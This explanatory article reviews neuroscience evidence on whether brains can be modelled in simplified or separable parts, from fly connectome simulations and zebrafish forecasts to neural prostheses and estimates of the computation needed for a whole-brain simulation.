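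Showing animals many different things gives a very different result. Stringer and colleagues, in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019), showed mice thousands of natural images while recording about 10,000 neurons. When they ranked the patterns of activity across these neurons by variance, the variance of the nth pattern was proportional to 1/n, so the hundredth still had a hundredth of the variance of the first. They also proved that if the variance fell off more slowly, tiny changes in an image could cause large changes in the activity. The visual cortex therefore appeared to use about as many dimensions as it could while still responding similarly to similar images.

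In *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), Pospisil and Pillow argue that noise had distorted this estimate. With better statistical methods, they found that the variance of the later patterns falls off faster than 1/n, so much more of the response lies in the first few patterns. Models of the visual cortex also predicted these main patterns over 25% better than they predicted single neurons. These results make a compressed model of the mouse's visual cortex look more practical than it did in 2019.

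Human brain scans suggest the opposite. *Universal scale-free representations* (2024) reports that visual information in human cortex is spread across all the dimensions of its activity. These dimensions were largely the same from person to person, so even those that account for little of the variation in activity are probably not just noise.

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers count. One common measure is the participation ratio,

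D = (Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where λ is the variance of each pattern. Ten patterns with equal variance give a D of 10, but patterns with little variance hardly raise it. The table applies two measures to 2,800 patterns whose variance falls off at two different rates.

| Variance of the nth pattern | Patterns needed for 90% of the variance | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to 1/n | about 1,200 | 44 |
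| Proportional to 1/n² | 6 | 2.5 |

The same activity can therefore have 44 dimensions or 1,200, and a modest change in how fast the variance falls can reduce the 1,200 to six.

Manley, Demas and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling*, counted every pattern of activity, or dimension, they could reliably distinguish from noise, however small its variance. They recorded up to a million neurons across the cortex of mice that were free to run or groom. Sixteen dimensions related to behaviour held half of the variance, but the total number kept rising as they included more neurons, reaching the thousands with no sign of a limit. Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions* reports that over 90% of the dimensions had no connection to the mice's movements or to what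 they sensed. These patterns were spread across the cortex rather than clustered in particular regions. Alipasha Vaziri, who led the work, suggests that they may reflect internal states such as hunger or motivation, but nobody yet knows what they do.

Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026), in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, reached a different result using the participation ratio, a measure of dimensionality. They estimate that in a local part of the mouse's visual cortex, the ratio levels off by the time a few thousand neurons are included, at a value in the hundreds or more. They note that a measure like Manley's, which ignores how much variance each pattern has, need not level off.

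Dahmen and colleagues also explain why the number is so much lower than the number of neurons. In their theory, a network of N neurons has

D/N = (1 − R²)²,

where R measures how strongly the neurons drive one another, from 0 for no effect to 1 for the point where activity becomes unstable. With 10,000 neurons, an R of 0.5 gives about 5,600 dimensions and an R of 0.9 gives about 360. They estimate that R is usually above 0.8 in the visual cortex.

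Low-dimensional neural activity is not evidence for modules. Strong connections make neurons' activity vary together, which reduces the number of dimensions, while independent neurons would each add one. A densely interconnected circuit may therefore be easier to compress than a collection of independent parts, although it is harder to divide.

How much computation compression saves depends on whether the number of dimensions keeps growing with the number of neurons. Suppose each neuron receives 1,000 synapses from others in the model, and a compressed model has one variable per dimension, each of which affects all the others. For 10,000 neurons, the full model updates 10 million connections at each step. The compressed model updates about 130,000 with 360 dimensions, or 77 times fewer, and only 100 with ten dimensions. But if the number of dimensions stayed at 1% of the number of neurons,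 the saving would shrink as the model grew and disappear at 10 million neurons. Beyond that size, the compressed model would need more computation than the original unless most of its variables affected only a few others.

Variance is also a poor guide to which dimensions a modeller can drop. When Jonas and Kording looked for the main patterns in the activity of their chip's transistors, some matched real signals, such as the clock that synchronises the chip, but the patterns gave little idea of how the chip runs a game. A brain model that kept only the sixteen largest dimensions might likewise reproduce much of how a mouse runs and grooms while losing whatever the thousands of smaller ones contribute.

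## How well do simplified models reproduce real neural circuits?

The most direct way to test whether a brain model needs a detail is to remove that detail and compare the model with a living circuit. The comparison means little unless the reader also knows which parameters the modellers fitted, because modellers can usually make a model match the data they fitted it to.

### A fly brain with one fitted number

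*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) models the fly's brain using little more than its wiring. It treats 127,400 neurons as identical leaky integrate-and-fire units. The strength of each connection is its number of synapses times 0.275 millivolts, positive if the sending neuron excites others and negative if it inhibits them. These signs come from software that predicted each neuron's transmitter from microscope images.

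The 0.275 mV was the only number they fitted; all the other settings came from earlier studies. They chose it so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons would make MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube (the proboscis), fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

Each synaptic signal fades in about 5 milliseconds, before the cell's voltage can fully respond, so one synapse raises the voltage by only about 0.04 mV at its peak. A resting neuron is 7 mV below its threshold, so about 160 synapses must act together to make it fire. Partly for this reason, activity in the model doesn't spread far. Even the strongest sugar signal activated only 455 neurons, or 0.4% of the brain. The sugar and water pathways each had nearly 400 neurons and shared 250 of them, but the sugar and bitter pathways shared only two.

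This looks like good evidence that feeding circuits form modules, but the model exaggerates their isolation. All its neurons are silent until stimulated. Many real neurons fire spontaneously and are closer to their firing thresholds, so a signal could spread further in a living fly.

The wiring mattered. Activating the sugar neurons made MN9 fire in every simulation with the real connection strengths, but in only one of 100 simulations with shuffled strengths.

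### What the 91% and 95% figures count

To test the model, Shiu and colleagues used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and checked whether the proboscis extended.

| | Proboscis extended | Proboscis did not extend |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 types | 1 type |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 types | 91 types |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. This is probably why Futurism, and an announcement that Human Progress reposted, said the model predicts motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. But most types have no effect on the proboscis, so predicting "no extension" every time would have been right for 87%. More informatively, the model identified 10 of the 14 types that do extend it, and wrongly predicted extension for only one other type.

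Shiu and colleagues' 91% figure covers all 164 predictions they could check, including these 106. The model got 84% of the other 58 right, including predictions about which neurons respond to water and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. Neither figure measures how accurately a simulated fly moves.

Some of the predictions were new. Researchers had thought one group of taste neurons attracted flies to food, but the model predicted these neurons would suppress feeding unless the sugar was strong. Experiments confirmed both parts. Another team has since built a wiring-based model of grooming, which pointed to a type of inhibitory neuron. Activating these neurons in living flies made the flies stop grooming almost immediately, according to the Kempner Institute's *Searching for Links Between Brain and Behavior in the Fruit Fly*.

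The model missed a neuron that probably triggers feeding by releasing other neurons from inhibition, because inhibiting a neuron that is already silent does nothing. It also failed on a neuron that seems to work through neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. The overall strength of synapses, which was fitted, mattered less than whether they excite or inhibit. When Shiu and colleagues changed the strength by 30% in either direction and adjusted the input to compensate, accuracy fell only to between 85% and 88%. But when they treated the transmitter glutamate as exciting neurons instead of inhibiting them, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

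### Training a model to see motion

The same small circuit repeats behind each of the hundreds of lenses in a fly's eye. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) uses this repetition to model 45,669 neurons and 1.5 million connections with only 734 adjustable numbers. In the model, neurons of the same type share a resting voltage and a time constant, all the synapses from one type to another have the same strength, and almost every neuron is a single compartment.

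They set these numbers by training the network to estimate how things move in video clips, not by fitting them to recordings of neurons. A second, small network read out the answer from the first network's activity at a single instant, so it couldn't detect motion by itself. They trained 50 versions from different starting points and compared the ten best with the results of 26 experimental studies.

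Researchers already knew whether 32 of the model's cell types respond more to light getting brighter or dimmer. The typical prediction of the ten versions was right for all 32. The model also identified the two groups of neurons, T4 and T5, that first detect the direction of motion in a real fly. Versions with the correct wiring but random settings predicted responses to brightness well and responses to direction poorly. Some of what a neuron does therefore follows from the wiring, while the rest depends on settings the modellers had to find by training.

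Training didn't always find the right settings. One type of T4 neuron responds to upward motion in real flies. In some of the 50 versions it responded to downward motion instead, yet their average error on the task was only 0.4% higher than that of the correct versions. Versions in which it had no preferred direction were about 1% worse than the correct ones. A model can thus do a circuit's job almost as well when some of its neurons do the opposite of what they do in the animal. That is good enough for a functional replacement but not for an emulation. A few measurements can correct such errors, however, because recording from one neuron type helps to settle the others. The versions that got this neuron's direction right also got the brightness preferences of two of its input types right.

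Lappalainen and colleagues also found that dense wiring made artificial networks harder to reconstruct mainly when the connection strengths were unknown. They built networks that recognised handwritten digits, then tried to reconstruct each one from its connections and its task. When they knew only which units were connected, the correlation between the reconstructed and original activity was 0.85 in networks with 10% of the possible connections, but 0.38 in networks with 80%. When they also had rough estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density.

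The visual model leaves out electrical synapses and neuromodulators, and it covers only one of these neurons' functions. Its predictions do depend on separating neurons by type. When the team merged all the excitatory types into one group and all the inhibitory types into another, the predictions were no better than with random settings.

### Simulated flies with bodies

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems showed a video of a simulated fly that walked to food, stopped to groom off dust and began to eat. In the announcement reposted by Human Progress, co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross said the emulated brain's own circuits were driving several behaviours. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted Eon had published the code for the brain, which came from Shiu and colleagues' paper, but not the new part that connected the brain to a body.

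A few days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained the connection. Virtual food and dust activate taste and touch neurons in the brain model. Every 15 milliseconds, the software reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands out of the brain and uses it to set the body's speed and turning, or to start grooming or feeding. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, then move the legs. The engineers chose by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body. They also fed in activity from Lappalainen and colleagues' visual model, but Eon calls this input "somewhat 'decorative'" because it barely affected the fly's behavior.

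Signals in this system travel from the body to the brain and back, but the brain model only influences when the fly turns, grooms or eats. It plays no part in computing how the six legs move. Shiu and colleagues' model already produced the feeding and grooming signals without a body, so the video adds little evidence about the brain. Eon itself warns against treating the result as proof that wiring alone can reproduce all of a fly's behaviour.

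In August 2026, Brunton, Abe and colleagues showed in *The digital sphinx* how misleading a realistic body can be. They connected a model of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* to a simulated fly. Signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body went to the worm's sensory neurons through random connections. An artificial network learned to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements copied from real flies. The simulated fly walked very realistically, although worms have no legs. All the learning took place in the artificial network, and Brunton and colleagues expect that a randomly connected network would have worked as well as the worm's brain.

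The same problem affected a burst of amateur projects in September 2026, after the release of the male fly's wiring map. Gizmodo (2026) described one that used the map to play the video game *Doom* and another that played *Super Mario 64*, though Mario repeatedly bumped into walls. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined the projects whose code he could find and concluded that most didn't show a full loop from sensation to movement. A virtual fly that played the rhythm game *Beat Saber*, for example, had learned a single track and made little use of what it saw. Other projects trained a flexible network on top of the fly's wiring or adjusted the wiring model itself until it could play, and Mineault wrote that the wiring was irrelevant in both cases.

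A simple check would be to shuffle the wiring, repeat the training and see whether the fly still plays. If it does, the fly's success isn't evidence that the brain model is accurate. Shiu and colleagues' model passed a similar check, because shuffling its connections stopped the feeding response.

### Why the worm is still unsolved

Biologists have had a nearly complete map of the worm's wiring since 1986, but nobody has built a simulated worm that behaves like a real one across its full range of behaviour. This may seem strange given the results in flies, whose brains have hundreds of times as many neurons.

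A 2025 article in Asterisk blames missing measurements. The 1986 map combined parts of five worms and didn't show how strongly each synapse acts or how each cell responds to its inputs. For decades, researchers could only find out by attaching electrodes to individual neurons, about three at a time. Most of the worm's neurons also change voltage gradually instead of firing spikes, so a modeller needs to know how much signal each cell passes on at every voltage.

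The worm's small size also makes it harder to model in one respect. Each neuron sends signals to about 11 others, so there are roughly 3,300 connection strengths to find. Two more numbers per neuron, as in the fly's visual model, bring the total to about 3,900. Treating matching neurons on the left and right as identical still leaves about 2,000, nearly three times as many as in the visual model, which has 150 times as many neurons. The worm's nervous system, as Seung pointed out, lacks the many copies of a few neuron types that make up the fly's visual system.

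Without measurements, modellers have had to guess these values or fit them to behaviour. In 2004 a team at Hiroshima University used machine learning to find settings that made a simulated worm react to a poke on the head as a real one would. Many other settings could probably have done the same. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, set out to simulate the whole animal but stalled for lack of data. Also in 2011, David Dalrymple, working on a rival project at MIT, wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020.

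The most complete attempt so far is BAAIWorm, which Mengdi Zhao, Tiejun Huang and colleagues published in 2024. It models 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, each with a realistic shape and many compartments, and connects them to a soft body in simulated fluid. The team adjusted the network until the correlations between its neurons resembled those recorded in real worms, and also fitted the link from motor neurons to muscles. With this fitting, the model reproduces one behaviour of real worms, moving towards food along a zigzag path. It leaves out more than half of the neurons, learning, and most of the chemical signals that travel without synapses.

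The worm's nervous system may still be divisible into parts. Pospisil and colleagues mention a linear analysis of the worm's wiring that found small circuits much like those they found in the fly. But modellers lack data on how the worm's neurons respond. Passive recordings often can't determine a model's parameter values, as Zanichelli and colleagues note and the lobster's stomach circuit showed. The light-stimulation experiments of Randi, Leifer and colleagues have begun to provide the missing data for the worm.

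### Models that learn from recordings

Modellers of vertebrate brains often train an artificial network to predict recorded activity instead of using a wiring map. In April 2025 Eric Wang, Andreas Tolias and colleagues published such a model of the mouse's visual cortex. They trained its shared core on about 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice watching films, then used much less data to adapt the model to other mice. The model predicts the activity of each recorded neuron from the video, the mouse's running speed, and the size and position of its pupil. Across visual areas, its predictions were 25% to 46% more accurate than those of the best earlier model.

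The model also predicted responses to kinds of video that weren't in its training data, such as moving dots and random noise, so it had done more than memorise responses to films. But its internal units don't correspond to the mouse's neurons and synapses, and nothing in its training required it to work the way the cortex does. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, it's a simulation, not an emulation. The model also has to be given the input. A video determines much of what neurons in the visual cortex do, but nobody can supply the equivalent for an area involved in planning or memory.

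The zebrafish larva allows a broader test because it is transparent, so researchers can record nearly its whole brain at once. For *ZAPBench*, Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) recorded 71,721 neurons in a larva for two hours while showing it nine kinds of visual display. A model is given either four seconds or four minutes of this activity and must predict the next 30 seconds for every neuron. It is scored by the average size of its error.

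The models mostly beat a simple forecast that each neuron would stay at its recent average. A second simple forecast, which ignored the fish's current activity and gave each neuron's usual response at that point in the display, was harder to beat. When the models were given only four seconds of activity and predicted 30 seconds ahead, only 53 of 120 runs beat this second forecast.

One result seems to favour modelling the brain in separate parts. Given four minutes of activity, a model that predicted each neuron from only its own past did about as well as models that combined information from many neurons. If neurons strongly affect one another, the combined models should have done better.

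The recording was probably too short and too slow to reveal it. The 71,721 neurons have about 5 billion possible links between them, and there were at most about 5,500 moments of training data to learn them from. The microscope also took nearly a second to scan the brain, while a signal crosses a synapse in milliseconds. By the next scan, a neuron's own activity may already reflect most of what its neighbours did to it. A model that worked directly on the video of the brain did best at predicting one step ahead from a short stretch of activity, which suggests that the other models missed useful information.

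Errors tended to be larger in the pallium, a region that probably helps the fish learn and remember. This might mean higher brain areas are harder to predict, but error size also depends on how active the neurons are, so a fair comparison would have to account for that.

Researchers have since improved the forecasts. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) reports that a language model reached expert-level performance at predicting the fish's activity by repeatedly rewriting and testing its own programs. *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) describes a network that was trained on a different set of larval recordings and predicts behaviour as well as brain activity. An interactive version lets users stimulate simulated neurons, but accurate forecasts of undisturbed activity don't show whether real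 neurons would respond in the same way.

Wiring data may help more. The ZAPBench teams have also been mapping the synapses of the fish they recorded. In 2026 Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* began offering researchers early access to a draft map of a six-day-old larva, with about 140,000 neurons matched to recordings of their activity. Modellers will then be able to add the real connections to a forecasting model and test whether its forecasts improve. If they do, combining neurons gave weak results because the models lacked data, not because the neurons are independent.

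Janelia, a research campus near Washington, D.C., is also investing heavily in research on *Danionella*, a tiny fish that stays transparent as an adult. Gerry Rubin, Janelia's head of biology, told Texas Public Radio's *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?* (2026) that understanding how the whole brain works requires seeing the activity of all its neurons at once. That may be necessary for discovering how the parts interact, but a finished model could still have separate parts.

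### Replacing part of the ear

A stricter test of separability is to replace a living part with a device and see whether the rest of the nervous system still works. Cochlear implants, the artificial ears that Hanson and Lee argued about, have passed this test. They do the job of the inner ear's hair cells, which turn sound into nerve signals. A processor divides sound into frequency bands, and each electrode stimulates the auditory nerve according to the loudness of one band.

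A cochlear implant uses at most about two dozen electrodes in place of roughly 3,500 inner hair cells, but many users can follow speech in a quiet room without reading lips. In 1995 Robert Shannon and colleagues showed why. They removed almost all the frequency detail from recorded speech, leaving three or four bands of noise that rose and fell in loudness with the original, and people with normal hearing could still understand simple sentences. Music and speech in noisy rooms need more detail, and implant users often struggle with both.

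The inner ear is an unusually easy part to replace. Most signals go one way, from the ear to the brain. Engineers know what the input is and that each place along the cochlea handles a particular range of frequencies. The user's brain also learns to interpret the new signals over months, which makes up for some of the device's errors.

Results are usually worse when implants are placed one step further along the auditory pathway. For people with no working auditory nerve, surgeons can place electrodes on the cochlear nucleus, the part of the brainstem where the nerve ends. Most of these patients can hear sounds and find lip-reading easier, but far fewer can understand speech by sound alone. This is partly because many have had tumours that damaged the area. It is also harder there to stimulate the cells for each frequency separately, and the cochlear nucleus contains several kinds of cell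 that process sound differently, so an electrode can't easily send each kind the right signal.

### Replacing a step in memory

The hippocampus is much further from the senses. Theodore Berger, Dong Song, Robert Hampson and colleagues have spent years trying to imitate how signals pass from one of its regions, CA3, to another, CA1. Their model uses the recent spikes of CA3 neurons to predict when each recorded CA1 neuron will fire. It adds up the effect of each spike, with extra terms for pairs of spikes because two together may not have twice the effect of one. When the total passes a threshold, the model predicts a spike. It contains no ion channels, dendrites or wiring map, and the team fits it separately to each animal or person.

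In 2011, researchers tested a model that predicts activity in one region of the hippocampus, CA1, from activity in another, CA3. They used rats that had to remember which of two levers they had just pressed. The rats did worse when a drug disrupted the hippocampus, but recovered much of their lost performance when the researchers stimulated CA1 with the patterns the model predicted. For this task, at least, a model that left out nearly all of the cells' biology could supply a useful part of the missing signal.

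The first results in people came in 2018 from a small group of epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. Each patient saw an image and, after a delay, had to pick it out from several others. The team recorded CA3 and CA1 during this task, fitted the model to trials that the patient got right, and then stimulated CA1 with the model's patterns while the patient viewed new images. Performance was 37% better than without these patterns. In a second test, patients had to recognise photographs seen up to 75 minutes earlier, and the improvement was 35%.

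A 2024 study of 14 patients had more mixed results. This time the team looked for fixed patterns that represented particular categories, such as animals or buildings, instead of predicting CA1's activity from CA3 moment by moment. Stimulation significantly changed how well patients remembered images in 22% of the combinations of patient and category, with almost two improvements for every decline. Among patients with impaired memory who were stimulated on both sides of the brain, it did so in 38% of combinations, with more than four improvements for every decline.

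These human studies are weaker evidence for separability than cochlear implants are. A cochlear implant works in people whose hair cells are gone, whereas this device added pulses to a hippocampus that was still at least partly working, and the patients' own neurons did the remaining processing. The rat experiment came closer to a replacement because the drug had impaired the tissue, but the stimulation still acted through living CA1 neurons.

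### From the edge of the brain to the middle

Most of the successes so far are models of circuits close to the senses or the muscles. Shiu and colleagues got their best results on short paths from taste to feeding and from touch to grooming. The models of fly and mouse vision both start from a known image. Researchers can control the input to such circuits and often know what the output is for, so they can tell when a model is wrong. The fly's visual system also repeats the same circuit hundreds of times, so a model of it has few parameters to fit.

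Few of these advantages apply to areas involved in planning or reasoning. These areas receive input from many others, and that input depends on what the animal has learned. The same cells may do different jobs in different tasks, and researchers seldom know what the correct output would be. Errors can also build up through feedback. If a device replaces an area that exchanges signals with its neighbours, an error in its output changes its next input. Errors in a cochlear implant have much less effect on its input, the sound that reaches the microphone.

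Higher brain areas may not need more biologically detailed models. A device using a simple model of CA1 helped rats remember, and such a model might help with other kinds of memory if researchers could record enough cells. But in the rats' task, the device only had to convey which of two levers the animal had pressed. A replacement for the hippocampus would have to handle events that nobody had chosen in advance and keep learning from them.

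## How much computation would a brain simulation need?

Published estimates of the computation needed to simulate a human brain differ by a factor of a million billion or more, mostly because they assume different levels of detail. Many of them multiply the same four numbers:

operations per second = neurons × connections per neuron × updates per second × operations per update

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and, on one common estimate, 100 trillion (10¹⁴) synapses, or about 1,200 per neuron. A simulation that updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, with one operation per update, would need 10¹⁴ × 10⁴ = 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. If it instead updated a synapse only when a spike arrived, once a second on average, and used ten operations per update, it would need 10¹⁴ × 10 = 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a thousandth as much computation for the same brain.

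In models that divide neurons into compartments, simulating the compartments may take most of the computation. In that case, the formula uses the number of compartments instead of the number of connections.

### The 2008 estimates

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated what it would take to simulate a human brain at most of the eleven levels of detail in their roadmap. The table shows their estimates for real-time simulation, in which one simulated second takes one second to compute.

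| Level of detail | What the model stores | FLOP/s | Memory (petabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Groups of neurons | 10¹³ connections | 10¹⁵ | 0.05 |
| 4. Spiking neurons | 10¹⁵ connections | 10¹⁸ | 8 |
| 5. Voltages and currents in compartments | 10¹⁶ variables | 10²² | 10 |
| 6. Concentrations of small molecules | 10¹⁸ variables | 10²⁵ | 1,000 |
| 7. Concentrations of proteins | 10¹⁹ variables | 10²⁶ | 10,000 |
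| 8. States of protein complexes | 10²⁰ variables | 10²⁷ | 100,000 |
| 9. Positions of protein complexes | 10²¹ variables | 10³⁰ | 1 million |
| 10. Single molecules | 10²⁵ molecules | 10⁴³ | 310 billion |

A compartment model of the brain needs 10,000 times as many operations as a spiking-neuron model but only 1.25 times as much memory, so it does far more computation on each stored number. In still more detailed models, memory also grows quickly.

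Sandberg and Bostrom called their counts "quite debatable" and aimed only for the right order of magnitude. They estimated that a simulated body and a convincing virtual environment would together need less than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which adds little to the computation needed for a brain model at level 4 or any more detailed level.

### Carlsmith's four methods

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a 2020 report by Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, took four approaches to the question of how much computation would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, rather than to copy a brain.

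The method Carlsmith called mechanistic starts from the brain's parts and follows the formula above. He assumed that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, that each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes a second on average, and that a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to handle each spike. Multiplying these ranges gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, then scales up the computation required to match the size of the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this with the retina in the 1990s. He estimated that a computer could match its detection of edges and motion with about a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so by this method it would need about 10¹⁴ instructions per second. The method requires a part with a known job, which is easier to find at the edge of the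 brain than in the middle. It also assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computation for its size as that part does.

Carlsmith's limit method starts from the minimum energy that physics requires to erase one bit of information. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts could power at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. If the brain erases at least one bit for every operation that a computer would need to match it, then 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s is an upper limit. The communication method compares how quickly signals move around the brain with how quickly data move around a computer, but Carlsmith drew no firm estimate from it.

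He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, which might be very hard to write. He put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ FLOP/s below 10%.

The estimate would rise if neurons do more with each spike than Carlsmith's range allows. The artificial copies of a rat's pyramidal neuron give an idea of how much. Beniaguev and colleagues' network has about 10 million parameters and uses each one for a multiplication and an addition every millisecond, which comes to 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one neuron and 1.7 × 10²¹ for 86 billion. Spieler and colleagues' ELM neuron predicts the same spikes equally well with 8,104 parameters, so by the same count it needs 1.6 × 10⁷ FLOP/s per neuron, or 1.4 × 10¹⁸ for the brain. Using a more efficient model of the same neuron thus cuts the estimate more than a thousandfold. Both totals are probably too high, because most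 of the brain's neurons are much smaller than this one.

Learning, neuropeptides and astrocytes could also increase the computation needed, but slow processes need few updates. If each of 10¹⁴ synapses had ten extra chemical variables that change over seconds, updating each variable ten times a second would add 10¹⁴ × 10 × 10 = 10¹⁶ updates a second. That is well below the 10¹⁸ updates a second needed to update every synapse every tenth of a millisecond.

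### Scaling up from the mouse

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron requires 0.3 million FLOP/s if it is modelled as a point, or 4 million if it has five compartments, and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. Simulating a mouse brain of 70 million neurons would therefore require around 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and one to two terabytes. At the same rates per neuron, a human brain of 86 billion neurons would require 2.6 × 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes. On paper, existing machines can meet these requirements. The American supercomputer El Capitan has a speed of 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and 5.4 petabytes of fast memory.

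Simple scaling may overstate the number of synapses. About four-fifths of human neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are tiny cells with only a few inputs. One human-scale model of the cerebellum, described below, has about 80 synapses per neuron. But 15 kilobytes holds about 3,750 four-byte numbers, which suggests an allowance of thousands of synapses per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues also cite a study in which neurons in macaque cortex received two to five times fewer synapses than mouse neurons.

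Other simplifications make the estimate too low. Human pyramidal neurons are larger and harder to copy than those of rodents, so five compartments may not be enough. Neither model includes neuromodulators, glia or lasting changes in synapses, so a brain simulated this way couldn't form new memories.

The figures also seem to assume that the program updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it. If it instead updated every synapse every 0.1 milliseconds, a neuron with 3,000 synapses would need at least 30 million operations a second, a hundred times the point-neuron figure. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that the event-driven approach cuts the total by several orders of magnitude, but few GPU-based simulators fully support it. It also helps less in a dense network with high firing rates, where tracking so many events takes up much of the time saved.

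### A mouse cortex on Fugaku

One of the most detailed large simulations so far ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. It modelled the whole cortex of a mouse, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 regions. Tadashi Yamazaki of the University of Electro-Communications and Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, led the project, according to the university's *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025). The Allen Institute supplied the data on cell types and connections.

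Arkhipov told GeekWire that each neuron in the simulation had hundreds of compartments and that one second of activity took at most 32 seconds to compute. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the run used 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes (separate computing units) at an estimated 7.31 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

Thirty-two seconds at that speed is 2.3 × 10¹⁷ operations. Divided among 9 million neurons, that is about 26 billion operations per neuron for each simulated second, which is about 87,000 times the estimate for a point neuron and 6,500 times the estimate for a neuron with five compartments. The comparison is rough because Zanichelli and colleagues counted only the operations in the core equations, while the Fugaku figure comes from the speed of a working program.

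Any such calculation must account for how much slower than real time the simulation ran. Sandberg and Bostrom quote 0.5 million FLOP/s per neuron for a 2006 simulation of 22 million neurons with six compartments each, which looks close to the modern estimates. But that run took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second, so keeping up with a real brain would have required about 3 billion FLOP/s per neuron.

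Even the Fugaku model simplifies its dendrites. According to the website of Neulite, the program that ran the simulation, the neurons follow a "perisomatic" model. In such models, the voltage-sensitive channels are at the cell body and the branches conduct passively. Adding active channels to the branches, where much of a pyramidal neuron's complexity comes from, would require even more computation. The model also lacks learning, neuromodulators and detailed sensory input.

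With the same computation per neuron, simulating a human brain would need 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, about a fifth of Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimate for this level of detail. That would take nearly 1,300 El Capitan supercomputers running at full speed. Arkhipov expects that a similar model of a macaque's brain, with 6 billion neurons, would fit on Fugaku. It would run very slowly, taking about six hours to simulate one second of activity if the time grew in proportion to the number of neurons.

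### Human-scale runs

Researchers have simulated networks as large as a human brain only by using point neurons. In the first attempt, in 2005, Eugene Izhikevich simulated 100 billion neurons on a cluster of 27 processors, and one second of activity took 50 days. Yamazaki's group later simulated a human-sized cerebellum on Japan's K computer, and a Chinese team led by Wenlian Lu and Jianfeng Feng simulated a whole brain on 14,012 GPUs. The most recent simulation, CerebroSim, ran on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen and was described by Feng, Lyu and colleagues in September 2026.

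| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Computing time per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich | 100 billion | 1,000 trillion | 27 processors | 4.3 million seconds |
| Cerebellum on K | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | 82,944 nodes | 578 seconds |
| Lu and Feng's brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 seconds |
| CerebroSim | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes | not reported |
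| Mouse cortex on Fugaku (detailed neurons) | 9 million | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes | up to 32 seconds |

CerebroSim sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, almost exactly the lower estimate for a human brain obtained by scaling up from the mouse. Feng and colleagues don't state how many seconds of brain activity the run covered, so the match doesn't confirm the estimate.

None of these models contains a real person's wiring. CerebroSim divides the brain into about 20,000 blocks and uses MRI scans to estimate how many neurons each block has and how strongly the blocks connect. It then draws the individual synapses at random, and they never change. Lu and Feng's team adjusted their model until its simulated brain scans resembled real ones, with a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. These runs show that a computer can hold and update a network the size of a human brain, but they give no evidence that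 the network can think.

The Allen Institute estimated in May 2026 that emulating a human brain would take something like an entire data centre and was probably a few decades away. It warned that even with that much computing power, scientists would have to infer what many neurons do from their connections and molecules.

### Why the processors spend most of their time waiting

The two newest simulations used only a small fraction of their computers' arithmetic power. CerebroSim ran at about 1.1% of its nodes' maximum speed, and the mouse cortex simulation ran at under 2% of Fugaku's. Much of the remaining capacity went unused because data could not reach the processors fast enough.

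Each LineShine node can perform about 120 trillion operations a second, but its fastest memory delivers only about 8 trillion bytes a second. To stay busy, the processors must do 15 operations on every byte they fetch, and delivering a spike takes far fewer. If the record of a synapse takes up 12 bytes, the node could do 180 operations in the time it takes to fetch it. Adding the synapse's effect to the receiving neuron might take only two, so the node would work at about 1% of its maximum speed, and faster arithmetic wouldn't help. The records are also hard to fetch efficiently, because a neuron's targets are scattered through memory and only a few synapses are active at any moment.

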